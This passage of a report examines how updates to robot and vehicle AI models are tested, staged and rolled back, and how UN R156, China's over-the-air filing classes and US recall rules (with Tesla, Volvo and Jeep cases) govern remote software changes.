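Here p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.0002, while 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is roughly 235,000 runs per version. If each run takes one minute, a single robot would need more than five months of nonstop work to test one version. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% would take only about 430 runs per version.

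Small trials with no failures are also less reassuring than they look. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

These calculations are optimistic because they assume that every run is an independent test. A robot that repeats the same task in the same room mostly produces the same result. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital robot that meets a wheelchair user in a crowded corridor with a wet floor at night. A hundred thousand daytime runs through empty corridors would not test that situation. They recommend setting a minimum number of tests for each critical situation and not letting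 good results in other situations make up for a shortfall.

Human supervision adds a further difficulty, because when an operator takes over, nobody learns what the machine would have done. Yang and colleagues describe a case with 500 runs, no known accidents and 12 takeovers. Between 0 and 2.4% of the runs would have ended badly without help, depending on how many of the takeovers prevented an accident. Similarly, a driver who brakes early while using a driver-assistance system may have prevented a crash or may just have been nervous, and the maker often can't tell which from its data.

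### Releasing an update in stages

No test before release can settle these questions, so careful makers limit how many machines get a new version at first. Yang and colleagues describe four steps.

In the first, shadow running, the new version receives live sensor data and computes what it would do, while the old version stays in control. This is safe and exposes software crashes, delays and obvious disagreements between the versions, but it cannot fully show how the new version would behave in control. If the new version had steered slightly further left, the camera would have recorded a different scene a second later, which shadow running never produces. *Physical AI* describes the same limit for tests on recorded data.

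The second step is a canary release, in which a small part of the fleet, or machines in a restricted area, run the new version in actual use. A small first group works well for catching common faults, such as the false braking in Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3, which early-access drivers noticed by the next morning.

In the third step, engineers compare the two versions situation by situation. Yang and colleagues list task success, unsafe actions, delays, human interventions and energy use as measures. In the fourth step, the engineers either extend the release or return to the old version, called rollback, according to limits they set in advance. Setting the limits in advance matters because a team that has spent months on an update will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

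A hypothetical example from Yang and colleagues shows why success rates alone are not enough to judge an update. A mobile manipulator, a robot arm on a moving base, gets an update to its camera's firmware. It still completes 96% of its tasks, but it has to go from seeing to moving within 100 milliseconds. Before the update, 99% of its control cycles took no more than 72 milliseconds. Afterwards, 99% take no more than 128 milliseconds.

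The delay usually does no visible harm, so the success rate stays the same, but it matters when someone steps in front of the robot. If a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second approach each other, the extra 56 milliseconds bring them about 15 centimetres closer before the robot reacts. Yang and colleagues would restrict the robot's movement without waiting for a collision, stop the rollout, save the logs and restore the last tested combination of firmware, model and calibration.

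The cause in this example is firmware, but a larger controlling model that takes longer to compute could have the same effect, so engineers need to test and restore the whole combination. *Physical AI* describes a technician installing new weights alongside software that still uses the old format for movement commands. The robot will then move in ways nobody intended, even if the model is excellent.

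An average over the fleet can hide a problem, as an average over test cases can. The Shanghai researchers describe robots that open vials in a laboratory, where a better fleet average could conceal a decline in robots with one version of the gripper. Suppose 90 robots improve from 94% to 97% while 10 with an older gripper drop from 94% to 80%. The fleet average rises to 95.3%, but the owners of the 10 older-gripper robots have much worse machines.

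Comparing last month's results with this month's can also mislead, because the work may have changed. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a fleet's success rate falls from 96.2% to 94.3% purely because the robots get more of the difficult jobs. *Physical AI* therefore recommends keeping some robots on the old version during the trial, so that both versions face the same conditions.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the robotics group SparkLab and several universities, says that a minor change may need only targeted tests, while a change to a robot's core behaviour or physical abilities may require a new evaluation of the whole system. Replacing the model that controls a robot would usually be the second kind of change. The survey also says that a better average score is not enough to justify releasing an update.

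These publications offer this as advice but don't show how many makers follow it or how well it works. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) describes one canary system for a robot arm and tests it with 100 trial releases in simulation. The experiments measured whether the system kept the robot's identity record stable, how much delay it added and whether it recovered from crashes, but not how often it would catch a worse model.

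### What staged release cannot catch

A canary release is still a test on a limited number of runs, so it can also miss rare dangers. A large fleet can collect 235,000 runs quickly, but those runs take place among customers and bystanders. In the earlier example, the new version would cause about 47 dangerous failures over that many runs, compared with about 24 for the old one. Updating only a few devices at first limits the harm per day but also delays the discovery of the problem.

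The first group may also never encounter the dangerous situation. Volvo's brake fault appeared only after a long downhill coast, and a trial group in a flat region could have driven for months without experiencing it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a record without harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

Staging protects only against changes the device maker knows about. If a supplier swaps the model on its servers without notice, the device maker cannot try the new one on a few machines first. The supplier may stage the release itself, but it would compare results across all its customers and could easily miss a problem that affects only one kind of device.

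Rollback has limits too. It restores the old software but cannot undo a spilled sample or an injury. Some firmware updates cannot be reversed, so *Physical AI* calls for a tested recovery procedure for them. Rollback is also another change for anyone who has adapted to the new version. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the update broke 20 that used to work, but undoing it would break the 30 that had started to work.

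None of the four steps checks what users believe about the machine. Human interventions come closest among the quantities that Yang and colleagues compare, but a driver who wrongly trusts the new version does not intervene. People who volunteer for early access probably watch the system more closely than later customers will, so a trial can go well partly because its drivers were alert.

The comparison by situation would at least show the maker where the new version does worse, which owners would need to know. Turning those results into useful advice is harder. Bansal and colleagues point out that an update can change a model's behaviour in many small ways at once, and that these changes are often impossible to summarise in terms a person can understand. Frequent updates make this worse, because owners would have to keep relearning how their machine behaves.

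## What must a carmaker show a regulator before changing a car remotely?

The requirements depend mainly on where the car is. In Europe, Japan and other places that apply UN vehicle regulations, a carmaker needs an audited system for managing updates, and it has to go back to the regulator if an update affects something the regulator approved. In China, it has to file its updates and needs a permit for some of them. In the United States, it generally doesn't need approval.

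The UN and Chinese rules build on type approval, the official approval of a vehicle design before sale. A carmaker submits an example of the design for testing and may then build any number of cars like it. Remote updates complicate this because a car that matched the tested example when it left the factory can drive quite differently a year later.

### The audit

UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) is the main international rule on vehicle software updates. It comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), it took effect on January 22, 2021. It applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates.

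RDW, the Dutch approval authority, sets out the steps in *Software updates*. The carmaker first sets up a software update management system, which is a set of company procedures. RDW, or a testing body it has designated, audits those procedures. If they pass, RDW issues a certificate for up to three years. The carmaker needs this certificate before it can apply for approval of the vehicle itself.

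The regulation, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, requires a carmaker to have procedures for identifying every software version in an approved system and any other systems that depend on that system. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must check that it is compatible with the last known configuration of the cars that will receive it. The carmaker must also record each update's purpose, which functions it may affect, whether the company sought approval and whether it passed its tests.

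R156 leaves the content of those tests to the carmaker. It requires "appropriate" methods but sets no minimum number of test runs and no limit on how many situations a new version may handle worse than the old one. A driving model with many negative flips could therefore satisfy R156, as long as the carmaker followed its procedures and the car still met the technical rules behind its approvals.

The authority can check at any time whether the carmaker still complies, and it can withdraw the certificate. If a certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid, so a lapse would affect the company's next model more than its current ones.

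### One steering update, step by step

Suppose a carmaker wants to improve a function that steers the car to keep it in its lane. It has retrained the neural network that finds lane markings, and the new version is better at detecting worn ones. The function is approved under UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment.

The carmaker lists the cars that should receive the update and checks their hardware and current software. It also checks whether other systems depend on what is being updated. If the updated network also supplies information to the automatic emergency braking, the update may affect a second approval, under Regulation No. 152.

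Next, the carmaker must assess how the update affects those approvals. It must establish whether the update alters any parameters that define the approved system, or adds, changes or enables a function. It must also consider whether the approval documents need new entries and whether the existing test results still cover the modified car.

When the change is to a learned model, the difficult part is deciding whether the earlier test results still hold. New weights leave the camera, the steering motor and the name of the function unchanged, so a list of parameters might show no change. But the old results came from a different network. A careful carmaker would repeat the approval tests with the new network before relying on those results. R156 does not explicitly require this every time a company retrains a model.

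If the carmaker concludes that the approval still covers the car, it records this and can release the update without asking the authority. Otherwise it applies to the authority, which can accept that the changed design still complies or demand a new test report. The authority can then extend the existing approval, but a large enough change may need a new approval.

R156 also sets conditions for the installation:

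- The car must have enough power to finish the update and to recover if it fails.
- If installing the update during a journey could be unsafe, the carmaker must make sure that nobody can drive the car until it has finished.
- If the update needs a skilled step, such as recalibrating a sensor, it can go ahead only when a qualified person is present or controls the process.
- After a failed or interrupted update, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

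The carmaker must also be able to inform the user before and after the update.

These conditions protect only the installation. They would not make the car return to the old version because the new network steers badly.

The process also depends on the carmaker's judgement of its own product, and the authority may see that judgement only in a later audit. This can work when the company knows what it has changed, but even an honest assessment of Volvo's faulty brake software would probably have found nothing to report.

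### What the RXSWIN identifies

An inspector can find out which approved software a car has by reading its RXSWIN (RX Software Identification Number) through the car's diagnostic socket. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. The code for steering software starts with "RX79", followed by the carmaker's own number for the software, as UL Solutions' *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* explains.

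The carmaker keeps a register of the software each RXSWIN covers. The register contains version numbers and integrity data such as a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does.

UL Solutions, a certification company, advises carmakers to use a different RXSWIN for each software version, but the regulation requires a new one only if the new software leads to an extension or a new approval. In the steering example, if the carmaker decides the old test results still apply, the car gets a new network but keeps its old RXSWIN.

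An unchanged RXSWIN therefore doesn't prove that the model is the same. New weights produce a new hash, so the difference would appear in the register, but the carmaker holds the register and shows it to the authorities when they need it. An owner or a roadside inspector with a diagnostic tool would see only the RXSWIN.

Under the original text of R156, carmakers that don't store RXSWINs in the car must declare their software versions to the authority and update that declaration whenever a version changes. This is one of the few ways an authority would learn of a new version that needed no new approval.

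### The 2026 amendments

The World Forum adopted a revised R156, known as the 01 series of amendments, in November 2025. *UN R156* (2025), a page on the vehicle regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, records 42 votes in favour and none against. No country objected within six months, so the amendments became binding on June 4, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU N° 156* (2026). Carmakers may have to change their procedures to meet the new version. A late edit requires certificates to state which version they cover, according to *UN R156*.

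After voting for the new version, regulators were still discussing what it means for the RXSWIN. Under the interpretation in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a summary of a paper from the UN task force on software updates, a carmaker that updates registered cars must assign an RXSWIN to every approval that the update process assesses. It can leave out systems it does not plan to update. This interpretation would make RXSWINs much more common.

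The same paper proposes deleting the duty to declare each version change, on the grounds that carmakers will now declare software versions under each regulation anyway. That would save paperwork, but authorities could hear less often about changes that do not lead to a new approval, which are the ones most likely to go unnoticed.

The regulations on steering, braking and driver assistance also need matching provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to add them to 13 regulations at once. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), the international carmakers' association, OICA, had doubted in February that this was worthwhile and warned of circular references between R156 and the other regulations. In September the responsible UN working party put the amended text on the agenda of its next session. A further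 edit, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, would remove a proposed duty to comply with the new R156 from the regulations on automated lane keeping and driver assistance.

Part of the plan deals with a problem that carmakers raised years ago. Type approval law was written for new cars, but updates go to cars that are already registered and owned. In a presentation, Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for national laws to allow updates that affect the approval of registered vehicles. The 2026 proposal would let a carmaker obtain separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones. This would help when the rules for new cars have become stricter, or when new cars have different hardware that older ones lack.

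Countries have also disagreed about whether the same authority should certify a carmaker's update procedures and approve its vehicles. According to the papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Germany reported a case in which different authorities had done the two jobs, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. Germany wanted one authority to do both. The UK replied that this would have huge consequences for companies that work with several authorities, and suggested better exchange of information as a first step. The two countries later joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a proposal on the subject.

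### Does R156 cover a model on a server?

R156 defines software as the part of an electronic control system "that consists of digital data and instruction". Weights stored in the car are digital data in such a system, so they count as software. The definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters, so a new following-distance setting would also count, even if the weights stayed the same.

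R156 fits a model in a data centre much less well than one installed in the car. It defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, and executing an update as installing and activating what the car has downloaded. The car installs nothing when a company replaces a model on its server.

The more natural reading of R156 is that it does not cover server-side changes, because its rules on battery power, recovery and driving during installation only make sense for software inside the vehicle. But R156 does not define "electronic control system", so one could argue that the term includes a server that helps control an approved function.

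This gap probably matters little so far for steering and braking. A moving car cannot rely on a mobile connection, so the models that control it run on board. Voice assistants often run on servers, but they are usually not part of what the authority approved, so replacing their models would not raise the question of a new approval.

Driverless cars are a harder case because some of them get remote help. A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which the car keeps driving itself but receives information. If a company used an AI model on a server for remote assistance, replacing that model could change how its cars get around a blocked road. The paper suggests that regulators consider new requirements for remote support.

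An authority could still act if a server-side change made an approved function break its regulation, because the function has to comply wherever the computing happens. But without the records that R156 requires for updates, the authority would find it harder to establish what had changed and when.

### China's four classes of update

China has its own system. On February 25, 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which admits vehicles to the market, and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees recalls, issued a joint notice on over-the-air updates. It applies to connected cars with driver assistance. The law firm CMS sets out its four classes in CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*:

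| What the update does | What the carmaker needs |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | A filing with the authorities |
| Changes a main technical parameter | A product change permit and a filing, both before release |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | A permit under the rules for admitting vehicles |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | The recall procedure; production can resume only with a change permit if a main parameter changes |

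The main difference from R156, shown in the first row, is that in China a carmaker has to file an update, as well as keep records of it, even when it sees no effect on an approval. Under the UN rules, it only keeps its own records. China's market regulator evaluates the filings, partly to stop companies from using updates to hide defects. A Chinese official should therefore at least know that a minor update exists.

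The 2025 notice also expanded the list of main technical parameters to cover driving and parking assistance, the update function, and how the car senses its surroundings. Carmakers had until June 1, 2025, to supply this information for models already on the market.

Power output looks like a main technical parameter, so a permanent version of Xiaomi's horsepower cut would probably need a permit. A retrained driving model is harder to classify. If it uses the same sensors and offers the same functions, the car's main technical parameters might not change, and a filing might be enough even though the car drives differently.

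An update's class also depends on whether the system counts as driver assistance or autonomous driving. China calls systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision "combined driver assistance", or Level 2, though CMS notes that the notice does not define the term. Most driving models in private cars are Level 2, so their updates would normally fall into one of the first two classes.

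A car of any class must still meet the technical standards after an update, so those standards partly determine what an update may do. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists a mandatory standard, effective July 1, 2027, for Level 3 and 4 systems, which can drive without constant supervision in at least some conditions. A separate standard, GB 47955-2026, covers Level 2. In October the authorities published draft rules on how carmakers must validate safety-relevant software functions.

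CMS points out that the 2025 notice contains no penalties of its own, so older laws apply. Under the recall rules, a carmaker that persistently fails to file required information could face a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large company.

The penalties became more serious in August 2026, when four ministries began a year of inspections. Their notice, translated in Sinocism's *Notice on Launching a Special Campaign to Improve the Production Conformity* (2026), lists the testing and validation of new technologies among its four targets. According to The Next Web's *A rethink for China's carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026), carmakers may not change technical parameters over the air once test samples are sealed. Those that break the rules risk public naming, suspension from the catalogue of approved products and a ban on registering new models.

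China's 2025 notice still allows a carmaker to change parameters if it gets a permit. The Next Web therefore seems to go too far in concluding that Europe asks carmakers to assess whether an update changes what an authority approved, while the Chinese campaign tells them not to change it. The campaign's ban makes most sense as a way to stop companies from testing a car in one configuration and selling it in another, or altering cars that inspectors are about to examine. It would cover a new AI driving model only if installing it changed a listed parameter.

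### The new UN rules on automated driving

The UN is introducing a separate regulation, No. 185, for cars that drive themselves. The World Forum adopted it on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on July 30, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

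Carmakers will need an audited safety management system (UN News, 2026) and a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A safety case suits automated driving better than a short list of pass-or-fail tests, because no such list could cover everything that happens on a road. Carmakers must also monitor the driving system after release.

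A safety case describes a particular driving system. If the carmaker replaces the model, some of the evidence, such as brake tests, will still apply, but the results of simulated drives may not. The carmaker would need to work out which evidence to renew.

Regulators do not appear to have settled how large a change must be before this requires new validation or a new approval. In November 2025 the UK proposed deleting from the draft a paragraph on validating software updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. A May 2026 list of further work, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes "system updates and thresholds". More recently, seven parties including the US, China and the EU asked for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments. They plan to have the last drafts by January 2029, and driving models are likely to change many times before then.

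Three proposals from October 2026 differ on how regulators might deal with new models. The Netherlands suggested auditing how a company manages its AI, including its training data, tests and control of changes. One stated advantage is that the authority would not have to re-approve model updates. Such an audit resembles the one under R156 and has a similar weakness, because a company with excellent procedures can still release a model that drives worse.

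Japan focused on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. It pointed out that outsiders can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, that its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan wants regulators to consider whether these systems need their own requirements, in which case the Dutch approach might not be enough.

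The UK and its approval authority looked at approving the driving system separately from the car, as regulators already do with tyres and lights. A supplier could then have its system assessed once for several car models, which might be practical if it sells the same driving model to many carmakers. The British paper warns that legal responsibility could be unclear and that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker.

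### The United States

American carmakers certify for themselves that a car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal authority has to approve the design before sale. The same applies to later updates, so Tesla could start sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving to customers in November without first showing a regulator any test results. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars, but that requirement does not apply to a driver-assistance system like this one.

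A car must still meet the federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate a defect and seek a recall after the release. But those standards contain no general test of how well a driving model drives, so self-certification is weak evidence of a new model's quality.

The new UN rules might change this slightly. Besides Regulation No. 185, the UN has prepared a global technical regulation with similar requirements, under a different treaty that the US has joined. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that countries can apply it through either self-certification or type approval, so the US could adopt it without introducing type approval.

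The US does not have to adopt the regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that a country can decline to incorporate such a regulation if it explains why in writing. NHTSA also asked whether the draft conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation. The agency has since begun to update its own voluntary guidance on automated driving. One possible chapter would cover safety monitoring and improvements after release, and the comment period is due to run until July 31, 2027.

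### Is it better to require approval first?

The best argument for prior approval is that someone outside the company checks the update before it reaches customers. An outside reviewer isn't under the release-date pressure that can lead a company's team to decide that a change is minor. The US cases from 2021 and 2025 also show that an update can affect many people before anyone intervenes. The faulty Jeep update reached more than 24,000 cars within days.

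It is less certain that an authority would have found those faults. Volvo's brakes failed only after about 100 seconds of coasting downhill in a particular mode, so an approval test would have had to include that situation to catch the fault. Testing for rare failures of a driving model could take hundreds of thousands of runs, which no authority is likely to repeat for each release. Prior approval seems more useful against deliberate changes, such as limits on power or battery charging, because the carmaker can describe them and the authority can ask for the reasons.

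The usual objection is that approval delays safety fixes. Volvo released its repair five days after its engineers reproduced the brake fault. If Volvo had needed to wait another two weeks for approval, the 11,469 affected American cars would together have spent up to 160,000 more days on the road with the fault. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because Volvo could still have warned drivers and some owners were slow to install the repair.

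This objection is weaker against R156 than against a rule requiring approval for every update. A repair that restores the behaviour the authority approved may not affect the approval, so the carmaker could release it immediately. But the same exemption would apply to a faulty update that the carmaker believes is harmless. A fast route for urgent repairs, with a full review afterwards, would reduce the delay without exempting every update the carmaker considers minor.

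The number of releases is a bigger problem than single emergencies. Carmakers in China issue nearly three over-the-air releases a day. If each one needed a thorough review, the authorities would need many more experts, or the reviews would become a formality. Carmakers might also combine many small changes into a few large releases so they could file fewer applications. Large releases are harder to test, and when something goes wrong, it is harder to tell which change caused it.

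It therefore makes sense to reserve approval for the updates that matter most, as the UN and China both try to do. But they sort updates largely by approved systems and technical parameters, and a new driving model can change a car's behaviour without changing either on paper. For such models, it would be better to compare behaviour directly. The carmaker could run the old and new versions through the same situations and apply for approval if the new one did worse in any critical situation. R156 leaves room for this, because a carmaker already has to consider whether its test results still cover the car. The authority would have to choose some of the situations itself and keep them secret, since a carmaker that knew them all could train its model to pass.

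## When does a remote fix count as a recall?

In the United States, a carmaker can release a new driving model without approval, but it has to report an update as a recall if the update fixes a safety defect. The rule is the same whether the fix happens in a workshop or over the air.

A carmaker has five working days to notify NHTSA once it determines that its cars have a safety defect or break a federal safety standard. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), the period starts when the company knew or should have known of the problem, so delaying the decision does not extend the deadline. NHTSA accepts that companies send updates to add features, fix minor bugs or improve performance, but it expects a recall report when an update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

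The word "unreasonable" is open to interpretation. Raviv (2025), in *Over-the-Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers*, writes that NHTSA considers how much safe driving depends on the component, how often it has failed and in what circumstances. Raviv, a former chief counsel of NHTSA now at the law firm Sidley Austin, suggests that carmakers consider filing when in doubt.

After filing a recall, the company must notify owners by first-class mail, even if every car already has the fix. So Tesla still had to write to FSD Beta 10.3 drivers weeks after repairing their cars.

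Raviv counts 5 over-the-air recalls in 2020 and 24 in 2024. Those 24 covered 6,769,773 vehicles, nearly a quarter of all the vehicles recalled that year. More cars can now receive remote repairs, and companies may have become more willing to file recalls after NHTSA challenged Tesla in 2021, so the increase doesn't show that car software got worse.

### Tesla's update for emergency lights

That challenge grew out of crashes into parked police cars and fire engines. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021), the investigation covered 765,000 cars and a dozen crashes that had injured 17 people and killed one.

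Tesla had known about the problem for months. In a letter that April, NHTSA (2021) mentioned that Tesla was already working on updates to help Autopilot detect and avoid stationary emergency vehicles. In late September, without filing a recall, Tesla sent out an update to detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and adjust the car's speed.

On October 12, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla to ask why. The letter restated the five-day rule and asked for:

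- the events, internal investigations and studies that led to the update, and the dates of all releases, including any in "shadow mode"
- the models that received the update, and why others could not
- Tesla's assessment of whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation
- whether Tesla intended to file a recall and, if not, its technical or legal reasons

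NHTSA also asked how Tesla chose drivers for FSD Beta. It gave Tesla until November 1 to respond and warned that failing to answer fully could bring penalties of up to about $115 million. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor quoted in Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*, thought NHTSA clearly wanted a recall.

Tesla's reasons are not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021), a memo in the investigation file, records that Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response. The memo has the same date as the October letter, presumably the date of NHTSA's request rather than Tesla's response. Mihalascu (2021) reports in *Tesla Submits Partial Response In NHTSA Probe But It's Confidential* that Tesla had also requested full confidentiality for its partial response to an August letter.

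Tesla appears never to have recalled cars over the light detection. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2024) lists two 2023 recalls associated with the investigation, both about other problems.

NHTSA sensibly asked whether the update would have prevented the crashes, but even if it would have, that would not prove the cars were defective. A car from the 1990s is not defective for lacking automatic emergency braking, even though the feature would prevent some crashes. Whether the Teslas were defective depends largely on what drivers could reasonably expect Autopilot to notice, and Tesla told them to supervise it at all times.

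### The Autosteer recall

NHTSA's investigation eventually led to a recall, but for a different defect. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes an analysis of 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 because the data was insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions, and 111 did so after the driver accidentally switched off the steering assistance.

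NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) shows how inattentive some drivers had become. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. These drivers had still met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined capable steering with weak checks on the driver, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. After several discussions with the agency, Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023. It covered 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane.

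Tesla's filing placed the defect in the controls meant to prevent misuse rather than in the car's ability to detect obstacles. The remedy was a software update with more effective driver warnings. The update also included a suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to Teslarati, a Tesla news site.

Most cars received the update quickly, but NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 209,000, a tenth of the total, still lacked it in early 2024, the first period covered. By the end of 2025, 98.8% had it. Recalls that require a workshop visit normally leave a much larger share of cars unrepaired, according to Raviv.

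### Did the update work?

A high installation rate doesn't show that a remedy works. On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse.

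PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes a letter in which NHTSA reported testing cars with the camera obscured and finding no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the remedy. This is a serious weakness if a driver can defeat the monitoring by covering a camera, but the result does not show how well the remedy works when the camera has a clear view.

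The 20 crashes are harder to interpret. NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three categories in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month, so 20 in the roughly four months after the recall could be an improvement. But some cars received the update late, NHTSA may not yet have had all the reports, and a fair comparison would need to account for the miles driven with Autopilot on.

NHTSA is also looking into other updates that Tesla sent after the recall. They appeared to address the same concerns, but Tesla had not included them in the remedy. The agency is asking why, much as it did about the emergency-light update in 2021.

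As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to the inquiry, which it opened more than two and a half years ago. CBT News reported in November that the agency had since opened a similar inquiry into Waymo's software fix for school-bus violations.

### An improvement or a hidden fix?

Tesla's 2019 battery updates show how hard it can be to tell an improvement from a repair. On April 21, 2019, a Model S caught fire in a Shanghai car park about 75 minutes after fast charging to 96%. Three weeks later, there was a similar fire in Hong Kong. Both cars were parked with their cooling off and had often been fast charged.

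Tesla did not find a root cause, but it suspected small short circuits inside battery cells, made more likely by hard use. On May 15, three days after the Hong Kong fire, it released an update that lowered the maximum battery voltage in older Model S cars with a history of frequent fast charging. Tesla described this to NHTSA as a precaution while it continued to investigate.

A lower voltage limit also means less range. Owners reported losing 25 to 30 miles on average, and in September 2019 lawyer Edward Chen petitioned NHTSA to investigate. He accused Tesla of using updates to "mask and cover-up" a dangerous battery problem.

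NHTSA denied the petition two years later. It found that Tesla had installed the new software in 61,781 American cars but that the limit had taken effect in only about 2,062. By August 2021, Tesla had fully restored the voltage in about 80% of those cars. NHTSA knew of no similar fires in the United States, and of none anywhere since May 2019. It thought an investigation was unlikely to lead to a recall order.

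The lack of American fires is a good reason for the decision. The lack of fires elsewhere after May 2019 is weaker evidence, because Tesla introduced the voltage limit that same month. If the limit prevented fires, it also removed the evidence that the cars had needed it. A company that repairs a dangerous fault before it causes many accidents can therefore make the fault look too minor for a recall.

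The case also gives reason to be cautious about complaints like those over "battery locking" in China. NHTSA examined 52 complaints of lost capacity and range from owners of cars that had the new software. According to Tesla's data, the limit had taken effect in only 30 of those cars.

Yang writes in *Can car companies no longer OTA as they please in the future?* that Tesla later settled a lawsuit over the updates for $1.5 million, paying each owner $625. The settlement compensated owners for lost range but did not establish whether the batteries had a safety defect.

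In a more recent case, NHTSA investigated Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners call a parked Tesla to them. Tesla released six updates to improve the feature. The last one, in November 2025, added object detections from a separate neural network, according to Electrek. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026 without a recall, because incidents were few and minor. It added that closing the investigation was not a finding "that a safety-related defect does not exist".

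In this case the public can at least read about the updates in the investigation file. If a company quietly fixes a defect that nobody is investigating, there may be no public record. Owners get no letter explaining the danger, and those who haven't installed the update don't learn that it is urgent. NHTSA publishes no count of how many cars still need the fix, and it cannot open a recall query into a recall that was never filed. Researchers also lose the company's account of what went wrong. Most of what outsiders know about the Tesla, Volvo and Jeep faults comes from such accounts.

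### Is "recall" the wrong word?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objects to calling an over-the-air update a recall. The word does suggest that cars have to go back to the maker, but owners may only have to leave them parked while new software installs. Headlines about two million recalled Teslas could easily mislead readers about what owners had to do.

But a driver whose brakes may fail needs to know, whether a mechanic or a download will fix them. The name "recall" matters much less than the duties attached to it, so NHTSA could perhaps use a clearer one, such as "safety remedy", if carmakers still had to file the same information.

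A stronger objection is that a company should not have to declare its cars defective because it has made them safer. CleanTechnica's *The NHTSA Wants Tesla To Declare A Recall* (2021) called NHTSA's letter "silly pettiness" on these grounds and argued that detecting emergency lights was a new feature, beyond what people expect from a car. Electrek (2021) suggested that NHTSA might see the update as a "stealth recall".

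CleanTechnica reasonably argues that if every safety improvement required a recall, companies might delay improvements or save them for new models. The law already accounts for this by requiring a filing only for defects that pose an unreasonable risk. The emergency-light update was a borderline case because Tesla developed it while its cars were hitting emergency vehicles. The case would have been easier to judge if Tesla had published its reasons for not filing.

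### China's rule

In a November 2020 notice, China's market regulator classed over-the-air updates that remove a defect as a form of recall, Yang reports. If the update does not work or causes a new defect, the company has to recall the cars again. The rule on new defects would apply to a case like Volvo's, in which a fix for a camera damaged the brakes.

Yang also describes why Chinese owners distrust quiet updates. In August 2021, the owner of an iA5, an electric car from GAC Toyota, complained that an update had secretly cut the battery's capacity by nearly 10 kWh and the car's range by nearly 100 km. An iA5 had caught fire while charging the month before. The complaint doesn't prove that GAC Toyota was hiding a defect, but if it was, this is the kind of update that would count as a recall under the rule.

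The 2025 notice that introduced China's filing classes for updates made the consequences stricter. According to Reuters, a company planning an update to remove a defect must "immediately stop the manufacture and sales" of the defective cars.

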